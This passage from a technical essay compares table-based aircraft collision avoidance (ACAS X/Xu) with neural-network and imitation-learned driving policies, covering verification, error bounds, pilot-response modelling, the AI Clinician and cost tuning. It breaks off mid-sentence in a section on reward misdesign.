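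These collisions show that the networks are unsafe, but they don't show that compression is the cause. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, and some of the faults may come from the table. Jeannin and colleagues had found billions of questionable entries in a table for the airliner version. Separating the two sources of error would require running the same search on the ACAS Xu table.

Much of the later work uses VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two open systems that Julian and Kochenderfer released because parts of ACAS X were not public. Both are simplified versions of ACAS X, so results for them do not apply directly to it. HorizontalCAS, for example, gives each aircraft a single fixed speed.

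Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine small VerticalCAS networks for intruders in level flight. The networks took up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table, and agreed with it 94.9% of the time. The researchers then calculated every way an encounter could develop and proved that neither system could reach an NMAC while accelerations and turn rates stayed within set limits. The proof failed with looser limits, but they restored it by adding online costs or by lowering the cost of an alert. Lowering that cost requires solving the explicit model again and retraining the networks.

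In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) tested larger VerticalCAS networks more strictly, by checking whether the networks' advisories always stayed inside the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. There were eight networks, one for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, two passed and the other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, a network reversed a climb into a descent, and an avoidable NMAC followed six seconds later. The two that had passed also failed when the intruder was climbing or descending.

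The number of regions does not show how large they are or how often an aircraft would enter one. The clearest example of average performance hiding a safety problem is a different network that Teuber and colleagues trained to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

A yes-or-no verdict can also be too harsh, since a single very improbable path to a collision makes the whole system "unsafe". Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculate an upper limit on the probability of a collision instead. They divide the inputs into cells and use a verification tool to list every advisory $A_c$ that the network could give somewhere in cell $c$. Then they assume the worst:

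$$\Pr(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\, \Pr(c')$$

This is the Bellman equation again, with the most dangerous possible advisory in place of the optimal one. It still needs the transition probabilities $T$, so an auditor needs an explicit model to assess the network's safety, even after the network has replaced the table.

### Storing the corrections

Retraining can fix a known error, but it may create new ones elsewhere. A *safety net* leaves the network unchanged and stores corrections separately. Engineers run the trained network on every grid point and save each point where its advisory differs from the table's. In flight, the system uses a stored correction if there is one and the network otherwise. The combination then matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, although a poorer network needs more corrections.

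Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) published the first open versions in August, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. The HorizontalCAS networks were right at 99.65% of grid points, and the whole system took up 4.76 MiB. The VerticalCAS networks were right at 97.77%, which left errors at about 800,000 grid points. That system took up 223 MiB, 99.4% of it corrections. This fits within the 512 MB of the newest flight computers that Christensen and colleagues cite, but is well over Julian and colleagues' target of 120 MB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would reduce the 223 MiB to about 20 MiB.

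The saving is less impressive than it looks because Christensen and colleagues trained their networks to output only the winning advisory, without the scores for each option, and a list of winning advisories is small. At one byte per grid point, it would take about 35 MiB for VerticalCAS and 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS, less than either safety net as built. ACAS X also uses the dropped scores to weigh uncertain states, combine intruders and apply online costs.

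The guarantee covers only the grid points. The system rounds any other state to the nearest grid point, so its performance between points depends on how fine the grid is. Damour and colleagues built an earlier safety net in 2021 that covered continuous regions, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and one pair of speeds. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the real system, ACAS Xu, is far larger than HorizontalCAS, with an estimated 1.2 billion states for each part, compared with 53,792. A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the table.

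A network may not be necessary, because Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compress the tables without approximation error in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. A binary decision diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are stored once. A property can also be written as a binary decision diagram, so checking it means searching the table's diagram for a state that breaks it.

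### What a driving network lacks

All these repairs depend on the table, which gives a correct answer for every grid point. Christensen and colleagues could use the same data for training and testing because their networks only had to memorise a known function. No such table exists for a network that drives from camera images. Its training recordings contain only one driver's path for each scene, often one of several acceptable paths, and they don't cover every scene.

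The ACAS Xu networks are also tiny, with five inputs and about 300 hidden units each. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 hidden units, which they place at the frontier for proofs that cover all inputs. Naumann and colleagues' driving network had millions of parameters and took whole camera images as input. Engineers could still check how a network that size responds to small changes in a single image. But to state a closed-loop property like Bak and Tran's, they would also need a model of how the camera images change as the car moves.

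## How do errors in the model or the data reach the behaviour?

A logic table is optimal only for the model used to compute it. If the model assumes that pilots respond faster than they really do, dynamic programming still finds the best action for every state, but for those faster pilots. A network that learns from recorded driving copies the drivers imperfectly, and a small mistake takes the car slightly outside the recorded situations, where further mistakes are more likely. Theorists have proved limits on how much each kind of error can worsen performance, and the two limits are almost identical.

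### Two bounds side by side

Suppose that, for every state and action, a transition model puts a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Imagine running the same policy in the real world and in the model, with both runs using the same random draws wherever possible. At each step the runs stay together with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps they are still together with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which is never less than $1-t\varepsilon$. Once they separate, assume the worst: one run costs nothing and the other costs as much as it can. If each step can cost up to 1, then step $t$ adds at most $t\varepsilon$ to the gap between the real cost $J$ and the predicted cost $\hat J$. Over $H$ steps,

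$$|J - \hat J| \le \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

If the total penalty for a run is at most 1, as when the only penalty is for a single collision at the end, the gap cannot exceed the probability that the runs separate at all, which is at most $H\varepsilon$.

This result is called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh proved the original version, for errors in individual transition probabilities, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Lobel and Parr give the form above in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), along with a sharper bound that tracks how much the two distributions still overlap.

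Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the matching result for a policy that copies an expert. Let the copy choose a different action from the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. Until the first difference, the copy stays in exactly those situations, so the chance of any difference within $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. After the first difference, the copy may face something the expert never met, so assume that every remaining step costs 1. One difference can spoil at most $H$ steps, which gives

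$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the copy and $\pi^*$ the expert. The factor of one half has gone because $\varepsilon$ is now an average, and the mistakes could all come near the start.

| | Wrong transition model | Imperfect copy of an expert |
|---|---|---|
| What $\varepsilon$ measures | Probability placed on the wrong next states | Share of steps with a different action |
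| Where it applies | Every state and action | The expert's own situations, on average |
| What the bound limits | Gap between predicted and real cost | Extra cost compared with the expert |
| Each step costs up to 1 | $H(H-1)\varepsilon/2$ | $H^2\varepsilon$ |
| Whole run costs up to 1 | $H\varepsilon$ | $H\varepsilon$ |

With an error of 0.001 per step over 40 steps, the smallest of these bounds is 0.04, which is far too loose to certify a rare event. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, reports simulations in which optimised logic had a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in about 7 of every 100,000 encounters. The bound is more than 500 times that rate. Lowering it to match would require an error per step below two in a million, and nobody can measure the behaviour of human pilots that precisely. Better algebra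 doesn't help much, because using the exact value of $(1-\varepsilon)^{40}$ only lowers the bound to 0.039, and Lobel and Parr construct a pair of models that differ by the full amount their sharper bound allows.

Designers also use the model to choose the policy, which can double the loss. The model may overestimate the performance of its top-ranked policy by up to the bound on prediction error, and underestimate that of the truly best policy by the same amount. Lobel and Parr therefore bound the lost performance at twice the prediction error.

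An optimiser also tends to choose actions that the model overrates, so an error that makes an action look too good affects behaviour more than an equal error in the other direction. *Model-Based RL* (Mao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two left-or-right choices, in which only going left twice earns a reward. Engineers fit a model to runs that went right twice. The model correctly predicts no reward for that path, but it can predict anything for paths outside the data. If it predicts a reward for going right and then left, the planner picks that path. If the engineers then refit the model on the newest runs alone, going right twice may look good again, and the planner can alternate forever between two policies that earn no reward.

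### When copying goes better or worse than the bound

The squared horizon is a worst case for imitation, and the choice of training loss can remove it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning that maximises the log probability of the recorded actions. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that the shortfall is at most about

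$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $n$ the number of recordings and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that training can choose among. The horizon does not appear. The log probabilities of the actions add up to the log probability of the whole run, so training fits complete runs, and what counts is how many runs contain a mistake rather than how many steps do. The result requires that the expert's policy is one of the candidates and that the network uses the same weights at every step. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

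Rare events still require many recordings. With a million candidate policies, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 14. Ignoring constant factors, limiting the shortfall to 7 in 100,000 takes about 200,000 recordings, and limiting it to one in a billion takes about 14 billion.

Steering angles add a difficulty because a network almost never reproduces a continuous value exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that the reassuring results use a measure of error that no learner can keep small when the expert's actions are continuous and deterministic. They proved that a copy's error in operation can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away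 on their own. For illustration, an offset that grows by 10% per step is about 45 times as large after 40 steps.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings do not reveal which system the learner is in. A learner that copies the recordings closely will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, sending no control input eventually did better than every learned policy. The theorem applies to learned policies whose output varies smoothly with the current state, with at most some fixed random noise added. Policies that commit to several actions at once, or that choose at random between distinct options, can avoid this failure. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system itself is unstable, no method can avoid it using ordinary expert recordings alone.

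A car's designers can round its actions to a fixed vocabulary, as NVIDIA does in Alpamayo-R1. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) found that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

Human drivers also make mistakes, and a network that copies them should ideally leave the mistakes out. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an expert whose action is replaced by noise in a share $\eta$ of steps. A learner that has only recordings may need about $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ times as many of them to match the expert without the noise, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run. Over 40 steps, that is a factor of 9 if one action in 20 is noise, and about 12,000 if one in five is, because completely clean runs become very rare. If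 the learner can ask the same noisy expert what to do in situations the learner has reached, the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with $H$. Their experiments used arithmetic and language models, so the effect on driving networks is untested.

### Pilots who obey half the time

The earlier alert example shows more clearly how a wrong model affects a decision. The best policy there was to alert at once if the collision probability $p$ exceeded 5%, but that calculation assumed that pilots always obey. Suppose they obey only half the time.

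An immediate alert used to cut the risk from $p$ to $p/10$. Now it does so in half the cases and achieves nothing in the other half, which leaves $0.55p$ on average. Waiting still has an even chance of the danger disappearing and an even chance of the risk doubling to $2p$. A late alert used to cut $2p$ to $0.4p$, and now it leaves an average of $1.2p$. With an alert cost of 0.01, the expected costs are

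$$\text{alert now: } 0.01 + 0.55p \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } \tfrac12(0.01 + 1.2p) = 0.005 + 0.6p$$

Alerting at once is better only when $p$ exceeds 10%. The threshold has doubled because an alert now achieves less and costs the same.

In an encounter with $p = 7\%$, the system that assumes perfect obedience calculates a cost of 0.017 for alerting and 0.019 for waiting, so it alerts. The real costs are 0.0485 and 0.047, so it should have waited. The mistake adds only 0.0015 to the cost, but the real collision risk after the alert is 3.85%, more than five times the 0.7% the designers expected.

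The logic chooses by comparing two options, and disobedient pilots make both worse by similar amounts, so the error mostly cancels. The safety estimate depends on the absolute level of risk, so it keeps the full error. A wrong model can therefore damage the safety estimate much more than the choice. Testing the logic in a simulator built on the same assumption about pilots would not reveal the problem, because the simulator would reproduce the 0.7% estimate.

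The "correct" decision in this example, waiting, is also the more dangerous one. It leaves a collision risk of 4.2% and is better only because it avoids half of the alerts. An accurate model lowers the total cost, but whether it also reduces collisions depends on the cost function.

### Real and simulated pilots

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told that crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and they collided about half a minute later. All 71 people on board died.

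At Überlingen, TCAS had picked instructions that were sensible if both crews complied, but it had no information about the controller's order. The version in service could reverse an advisory in some circumstances but did not do so here, and version 7.1 added a reversal rule that addresses this kind of encounter. The logic was rule-based, but an optimised table could contain the same assumption about how crews respond, as a transition probability instead of a fixed delay.

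Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer measured how much such an assumption worsens performance. They optimised three versions of the logic. The first assumed that pilots respond after fixed delays. The other two used the 2011 prototype's random delays and differed in what happens when the system changes its advice. In one, a pilot who does not respond to the new advice stops following any advice. In the other, a pilot who was following the old advice may continue to follow it. They then tested each version, and TCAS, with all three kinds of simulated pilot in half a million encounters.

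| Logic | NMACs per million, punctual pilots | Pilots who may stop responding | Pilots who may follow old advice | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for punctual pilots | 58 | 140 | 93 | 11.5% |
| Built for pilots who may stop responding | 59 | 72 | 65 | 12.9% |
| Built for pilots who may follow old advice | 73 | 79 | 67 | 13.0% |
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 206 | 47.5% |

The logic built for punctual pilots had 142% more NMACs when pilots might stop responding, and 61% more when they might follow old advice. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because less reliable pilots are harder to protect. Even logic built for pilots who may stop responding had 72 NMACs per million with them, so about 14 of the 82 extra NMACs per million in that case came from the pilots and 68 from using the wrong table. The wrong assumption damaged the choice of action as well as the estimate, and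 much more than in the worked example.

The total cost would hardly have revealed this. Using the prototype's own costs, including those for strengthened and reversed advisories, the two versions come within about 2% of each other, although the less suited one had nearly twice as many near mid-air collisions (NMACs). The better-suited logic avoided 68 NMACs per million encounters but gave about 14,000 more alerts, or roughly 200 per NMAC avoided, and the prototype counted one NMAC as much as 100 alerts.

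The two tables built for random delays performed similarly, even though they assumed quite different behaviour after a change of advice. Allowing for variation seems to matter more than describing it exactly. (The estimates have a typical standard error of 10%, so the difference between 58 and 59 means nothing.)

Asmar simulated encounters in which both aircraft carry a system and one crew ignores it. The risk ratio for ACAS X rose from 0.0019 to between 0.022 and 0.027, depending on which aircraft's crew did not respond. For TCAS it rose from 0.0025 to between 0.040 and 0.058. ACAS X still had the lower risk ratio and cut NMACs by more than 97%, but NMACs were 12 to 14 times as frequent as when both crews responded. Ignoring an advisory is a milder failure than the one at Überlingen, where a crew flew in the opposite direction to its advisory.

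Asmar also built a table on the assumption that the other aircraft has a system too and that its crew complies. The ordinary table is built without assuming any help from the other aircraft. When both crews responded normally, the new table's risk ratio was 6.5% lower than the ordinary table's. It was about 11% higher when one crew did not respond, and 8% to 25% higher against aircraft with no system.

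### A model counted from hospital records

Aircraft follow known physics, so the designers of ACAS X mainly had to estimate what people would do. In medicine, researchers may have to estimate the whole transition model from records. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

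The researchers sorted the condition of about 17,000 intensive care patients into 750 states. The action every four hours was one of 25 dose combinations, and the reward depended on whether the patient survived. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting what followed each action in each state, then used dynamic programming to compute the recommended doses. In the records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones.

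This is an explicit model solved by the same mathematics as ACAS X, but its numbers come from records that only partly capture why doctors made their decisions. In an invented example, one of the 750 states contains equal numbers of mild and severe cases, which the records do not distinguish. A high dose cuts mortality from 10% to 8% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors can tell the two apart, and give the high dose to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. In the records, mortality is then 36.8% with the high dose and 14% with the low dose. The optimiser therefore chooses the low dose, although mortality would be 30% if everyone received it and 24% if everyone received the high dose. More records of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

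Scarce data can also make a dose look better than it is. If each patient has a 20% chance of dying, four patients will all survive 41% of the time. A table with 750 states and 25 actions has 18,750 entries, so some rarely used doses will look excellent by luck, and the optimiser tends to select them.

The evaluation also used records. Researchers can estimate how a new policy would perform by giving more weight to patients whose treatment matched it, but few patients match it for long. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about one patient in 260,000 matches it for three days, or 18 decisions in a row. Gottesman and colleagues raised both hidden causes and the small number of matching patients in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which concerns this kind of research in general. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the AI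 Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment. These criticisms leave open whether the doses are harmful, which a randomised trial could settle but the records cannot.

### Learning the wrong cue

Driving networks can confuse cause and effect in a similar way. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a network that learns to brake from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, without using any information about pedestrians. It predicts the driver's actions in the recordings better than a network trained without the dashboard in view. When the network drives the car itself, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so it can't prompt the network to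 start braking.

This is called *causal confusion*, and extra information can make it worse. The car's own recent motion often misleads the network in the same way as the dashboard light. Suppose a recording made at ten images a second shows a car waiting at a red light for a minute. A network that always repeats what the car was just doing is right on 599 of the 600 images, an error rate below 0.2% on the expert's data, but it never moves off. Naumann and colleagues withheld the car's past path from their network for this kind of reason.

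The imitation bound covers this case, but the danger is easy to miss because $\varepsilon$ is tiny even though one mistake ruins every later step. The bound also assumes that the new road differs from the recorded ones only through the effects of the copy's own mistakes. Real roads bring other differences, such as new cities and unusual weather. The driving policies described earlier that performed worse on an empty road faced a distribution shift that should have made the task easier.

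### Remedies and their price

For an uncertain model, designers can optimise against a set of models instead of a single one. In a *robust MDP*, the Bellman equation uses the worst transition model in a set $U(s,a)$ of plausible ones:

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \max_{T \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big]$$

Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the standard theory of robust Markov decision processes in 2005. A robust policy is optimised for the worst case within a set of possible transition probabilities. If the true probabilities lie in that set, the policy's real expected loss cannot exceed the calculated one. The usual method picks the worst case separately for every state and action, so the policy may be needlessly cautious, guarding against combinations that could never occur together.

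In the alert example, suppose the designers know only that pilots obey between 50% and 100% of the time. Every option looks worst at 50%, so the robust system uses the 10% threshold. If the pilots always obey and $p$ is 7%, the robust system waits, and the collision risk is 1.4% instead of 0.7%. A robust policy limits the worst expected cost, but it doesn't necessarily cause the fewest collisions. The designers gain a reliable upper limit, since they would have predicted a risk of 4.2% and never seen a higher one.

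Widening the noise in a single model is simpler. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer did this with random delays, which increased alerts by about 12%. Designers have to know roughly whether pilots are slow or disobedient, because slow pilots need earlier warnings, while disobedience made early alerts less worthwhile in the worked example.

Inferring during the encounter whether the pilot is responding also helps, but it takes time. In one 40-second encounter simulated by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, the system's estimated probability that the pilot was responding took ten seconds to reach 95% after the response began.

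For imitation, the classic remedy is to collect corrections. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the right action.
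4. Add the labelled situations to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

The error rate $\varepsilon$ now applies to the situations that the policy itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uH\varepsilon$. If the expert can always recover, $u$ is small. With the earlier figures of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 40$, and a wrong action that adds at most 5 percentage points to the collision risk, the bound falls from 0.04 to 0.002. If a single mistake can make a collision certain, $u$ is 1 and the bound is 0.04 again.

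DAgger requires a half-trained policy to drive and an expert to label the correct action in situations that a good driver would have avoided. Ross and colleagues tested it on two video games, where crashes are harmless. Developers of driving systems now get corrections in other ways. Rowe and colleagues used a simulated teacher to label the situations that their camera network reached, and Waymo generates better manoeuvres for events that its Critic flags. Errors in the teacher or the Critic therefore limit how good the corrections can be.

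*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is not always necessary to query the expert repeatedly. One alternative is to add random noise to some of the expert's actions while recording, so that the data include small deviations and the expert's recovery from them. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as DAgger-like methods, and on a simulated humanoid it was more reliable. On a road, this would mean that the car sometimes swerves slightly with a person at the wheel. The other alternative is *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to a sequence of actions before observing again. This prevents small errors from feeding back into the next decision, but it works only if the system is stable without feedback. It also suits collision avoidance badly,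 because a car that has committed to the next second of driving cannot react to a child during that second.

Closed-loop training deals with compounding error by training the network on the results of its own actions in a simulator. But a simulator is a transition model, so the simulation lemma applies here too, and developers who move from recordings to a simulator exchange compounding error for errors in the simulator. If simulated cyclists are too predictable, reinforcement learning will find a policy that exploits this, much as dynamic programming exploits an error in a table.

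### Noticing an error and finding its source

Accidents are too rare for operational accident counts to be of much use in checking either kind of system. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. At today's 75 million hours a year, that is one collision every eight or nine years. If a change in pilot behaviour made the real risk five times the predicted risk, it could take many years to detect the increase from accident counts.

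With an explicit model, engineers can instead check the inputs, which describe far more common events. If the model assumes that every pilot obeys but only half do, the first ten advisories will almost certainly reveal the error, because the chance that all ten pilots obey is about one in a thousand. Radar recordings had already shown large variation in how quickly and how strongly pilots respond, which is why Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced the fixed delay. Engineers can also vary one assumption at a time, which made it possible to separate 14 unavoidable NMACs from 68 avoidable ones in the table of pilot models.

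Comparing a model's numbers with data can reveal errors only in quantities that the model contains. A model of pilots who respond late or never has no number for a controller giving the opposite order, so this comparison would not reveal the omission. The Überlingen accident did. The sepsis model's error is harder to detect, because every one of its probabilities can agree with the hospital records and still be wrong about what a dose does. Checking it against more of these records would make the wrong probabilities look correct.

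The usual input check for a learned policy is its error on held-out recordings, which misses the failures that matter most. The network that never moves off scores over 99.8%. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) proved that when a robot's learned commands pass through a conventional controller, the risk of failure depends on how strongly that controller amplifies errors as well as on the validation error. Ranking designs by validation error alone can therefore put them in the wrong order. Closed-loop tests reveal such failures, but they show only that the car left the road or failed to start.

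Engineers then need experiments to find the source of the error. They can hide the dashboard light or remove the other cars from the scene, and see whether the behaviour changes. Each experiment tests one guess, which someone has to think of first. The repair is also less certain, because retraining on new recordings changes weights that affect every other situation, whereas correcting the pilot delay changes the table only in ways that follow from the model.

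## Who sets the costs, and how?

In June 2014, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presentation *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014) gave a short list of costs: 1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), 0.01 for an alert, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthened advisory. These costs come from the 2011 prototype. ACAS X itself already had more cost entries, with different values, so the slides use the list only as an illustration. It is still the easiest way to see what a cost function commits its designers to.

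### What the ratios mean

Only the ratios between the costs matter. If the designers multiplied every cost by ten, the comparisons in the logic table and the resulting advisories would stay the same. With an NMAC at 1 and an alert at 0.01, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by at least one percentage point. The designers therefore accept up to 100 alerts, 99 of which may be unnecessary, to prevent one NMAC. Katz and colleagues put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below one in ten, so with these costs, preventing one collision is worth more than 1,000 alerts.

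Alerts have a cost because too many of them cause problems for pilots. Castle, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, said that engineers could design a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots all the time, but that a system also has to suit normal operations. Pilots who get too many alerts may also stop using the system. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) notes that TCAS alerts so frequently on approaches to parallel runways that pilots often switch its advisories off. According to Holland and colleagues, more than 80% of TCAS alerts recorded around busy US airports came during normal operations.

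In the earlier alert example, alerting at once was better than waiting if the collision probability $p$ exceeded $5c$, where $c$ is the alert cost. Doubling $c$ from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the threshold from 5% to 10%. The system now waits in an encounter with $p = 7\%$, where it used to alert at once, but it behaves as before when $p$ is 3% or 12%. The effect of a new alert cost therefore depends on how many real encounters lie between the old and new thresholds, which designers can find out only by simulating a great many encounters.

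### Fifteen months of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe how the ACAS X team set the costs. Over fifteen months, the team produced nine versions of the logic. For each version, they chose costs, computed the table, and ran it on millions of encounters from the encounter model and more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They then listed the problems and changed the costs to correct them.

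ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every metric in three groups: safety, operational suitability and pilot acceptability. The safety metric was the risk ratio. Operational suitability covered how often the system alerted when there was no danger, and how much each advisory changed what the aircraft was already doing. Pilot acceptability covered reversals and advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, both of which can make crews distrust the system. Because TCAS's performance set a minimum standard for both safety and alerts, nobody had to decide from first principles how many alerts to accept to prevent one NMAC.

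The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but ordered more climbs and descents. The team raised the general alert cost and added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. Reversals were a bigger problem, as the first version had nearly five times as many as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. By the ninth version, reversals were about two thirds below the TCAS level and the risk ratio was 1.48%, against 3.60% for TCAS. Strengthened advisories had become 6% more common because the system now tended to start with a mild instruction.

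Nobody believes that a second reversal is worse than a certain collision, as an infinite cost literally implies. A better explanation is that the cost makes up for something missing from the model. The modelled pilot may respond late, but doesn't become more confused with each contradictory order. With the prototype's costs, ten reversals would add up to 0.10, a tenth of the cost of an NMAC, so an optimiser could easily produce logic that uses them. The team could have modelled confusion by adding another state variable. Instead it banned the behaviour, much as TCAS already did with a rule that allows only one such reversal.

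The designers adjusted the costs until the behaviour looked right, so the costs are tuning parameters as much as statements of value. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether a high reversal cost reflects a considered view of how much reversals harm pilots' trust or compensates for a poor model of pilots. The same is true of the online costs, which the designers used for preferences the model could not express, such as giving no descent orders close to the ground.

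Changing the costs cannot correct every fault in a model. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that after six rounds of tuning, ACAS X still issued about 38% more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways. The model used for the optimisation did not include such approaches. Raising the alert cost would have reduced these advisories, but also useful ones elsewhere, so the developers used a separate table for those approaches.

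### Asking the people affected

Tuning by hand is slow, partly because several costs interact. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) reports that testing one set of costs took about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes. Engineers therefore use a *surrogate model*, a quick statistical approximation fitted to the results of sets they have already tested. It predicts the score of any untested set and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

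The search then tests the setting with the highest expected improvement. Suppose the best score so far is 10, and lower is better. The surrogate predicts 9.5 for one new setting, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10 for another, with a standard deviation of 2. The expected improvement is 0.5 for the first and about 0.8 for the second, because a result worse than 10 can be discarded and counts as zero improvement. The search therefore tests the second. Castle's slides show this automated search running on a cycle of about 20 minutes, with analysts stepping in weekly.

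An automated search needs a single score, so someone has to decide how much each metric counts. Lepird combined the metrics in a weighted sum, so the value judgement is made in choosing the weights instead of the costs. People find such weights hard to state but can often say which of two designs they prefer. *Preference elicitation* infers the weights from these choices.

For example, suppose design A has 100 NMACs and 100,000 alerts per million encounters, and design B has 150 NMACs and 90,000 alerts. An expert who prefers A thinks that avoiding 50 NMACs is worth 10,000 extra alerts, so one NMAC is worth at least 200 alerts. Design C has 80 NMACs and 110,000 alerts. If the expert also prefers A to C, avoiding 20 NMACs is not worth 10,000 extra alerts, so one NMAC is worth at most 500 alerts. These two choices narrow the exchange rate to between 200 and 500 alerts per NMAC. Lepird's algorithm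 narrows the rate using probabilities, so it can handle experts who contradict themselves, and it picks each new question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

In a small test with two metrics, Lepird first set the weights by intuition, at 0.990 for NMACs and 0.010 for alerts. With these weights, the search concentrated on very safe designs that alerted too often. The weights inferred from an expert's choices were 0.508 and 0.492, which shows how far an engineer's first guess can be from those an expert's choices imply. Each weight applies to a rate measured against its own target, so the near-equal weights do not mean that an alert is nearly as bad as an NMAC.

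The full exercise tuned eight costs against twelve metrics. Lepird's team showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilot associations, and asked which designs these groups preferred. Their answers raised one metric's weight from 0.05 to 0.23 and cut another's from 0.17 to 0.04. The groups also said that two metrics were better than expected and that two others should improve, at the expense of the first two if necessary. In the next round of designs, the two metrics they wanted improved got better by 6% and 8%, and the other two hardly changed.

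Lepird published these numbers without naming the metrics, to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". The first two metrics are about 26 and 2 per million, roughly what one would expect for NMAC rates. If they are NMAC rates, the people consulted were willing to accept slightly more collision risk in return for improvements elsewhere. That may well be a sensible choice, but outsiders cannot discuss it if they don't know about it.

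### Costs in learned systems

A network trained by imitation has no explicit list of costs, so whoever chooses and filters its recordings in effect sets them. The criteria used by NVIDIA's annotators and Waymo's Critic serve part of the purpose of the alert cost in ACAS X, but nobody has to express them as numerical trade-offs.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write the costs down as a reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the reward functions in 19 research papers on driving. It presents eight checks for common flaws in a reward function and works through ten of the papers in detail.

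One check by Knox and colleagues compares a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Any sensible person would prefer the second. The researchers could calculate the total reward in both cases for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher.

A stricter check asks how much risk the reward tolerates. It finds the probability of arriving safely, $p$, at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

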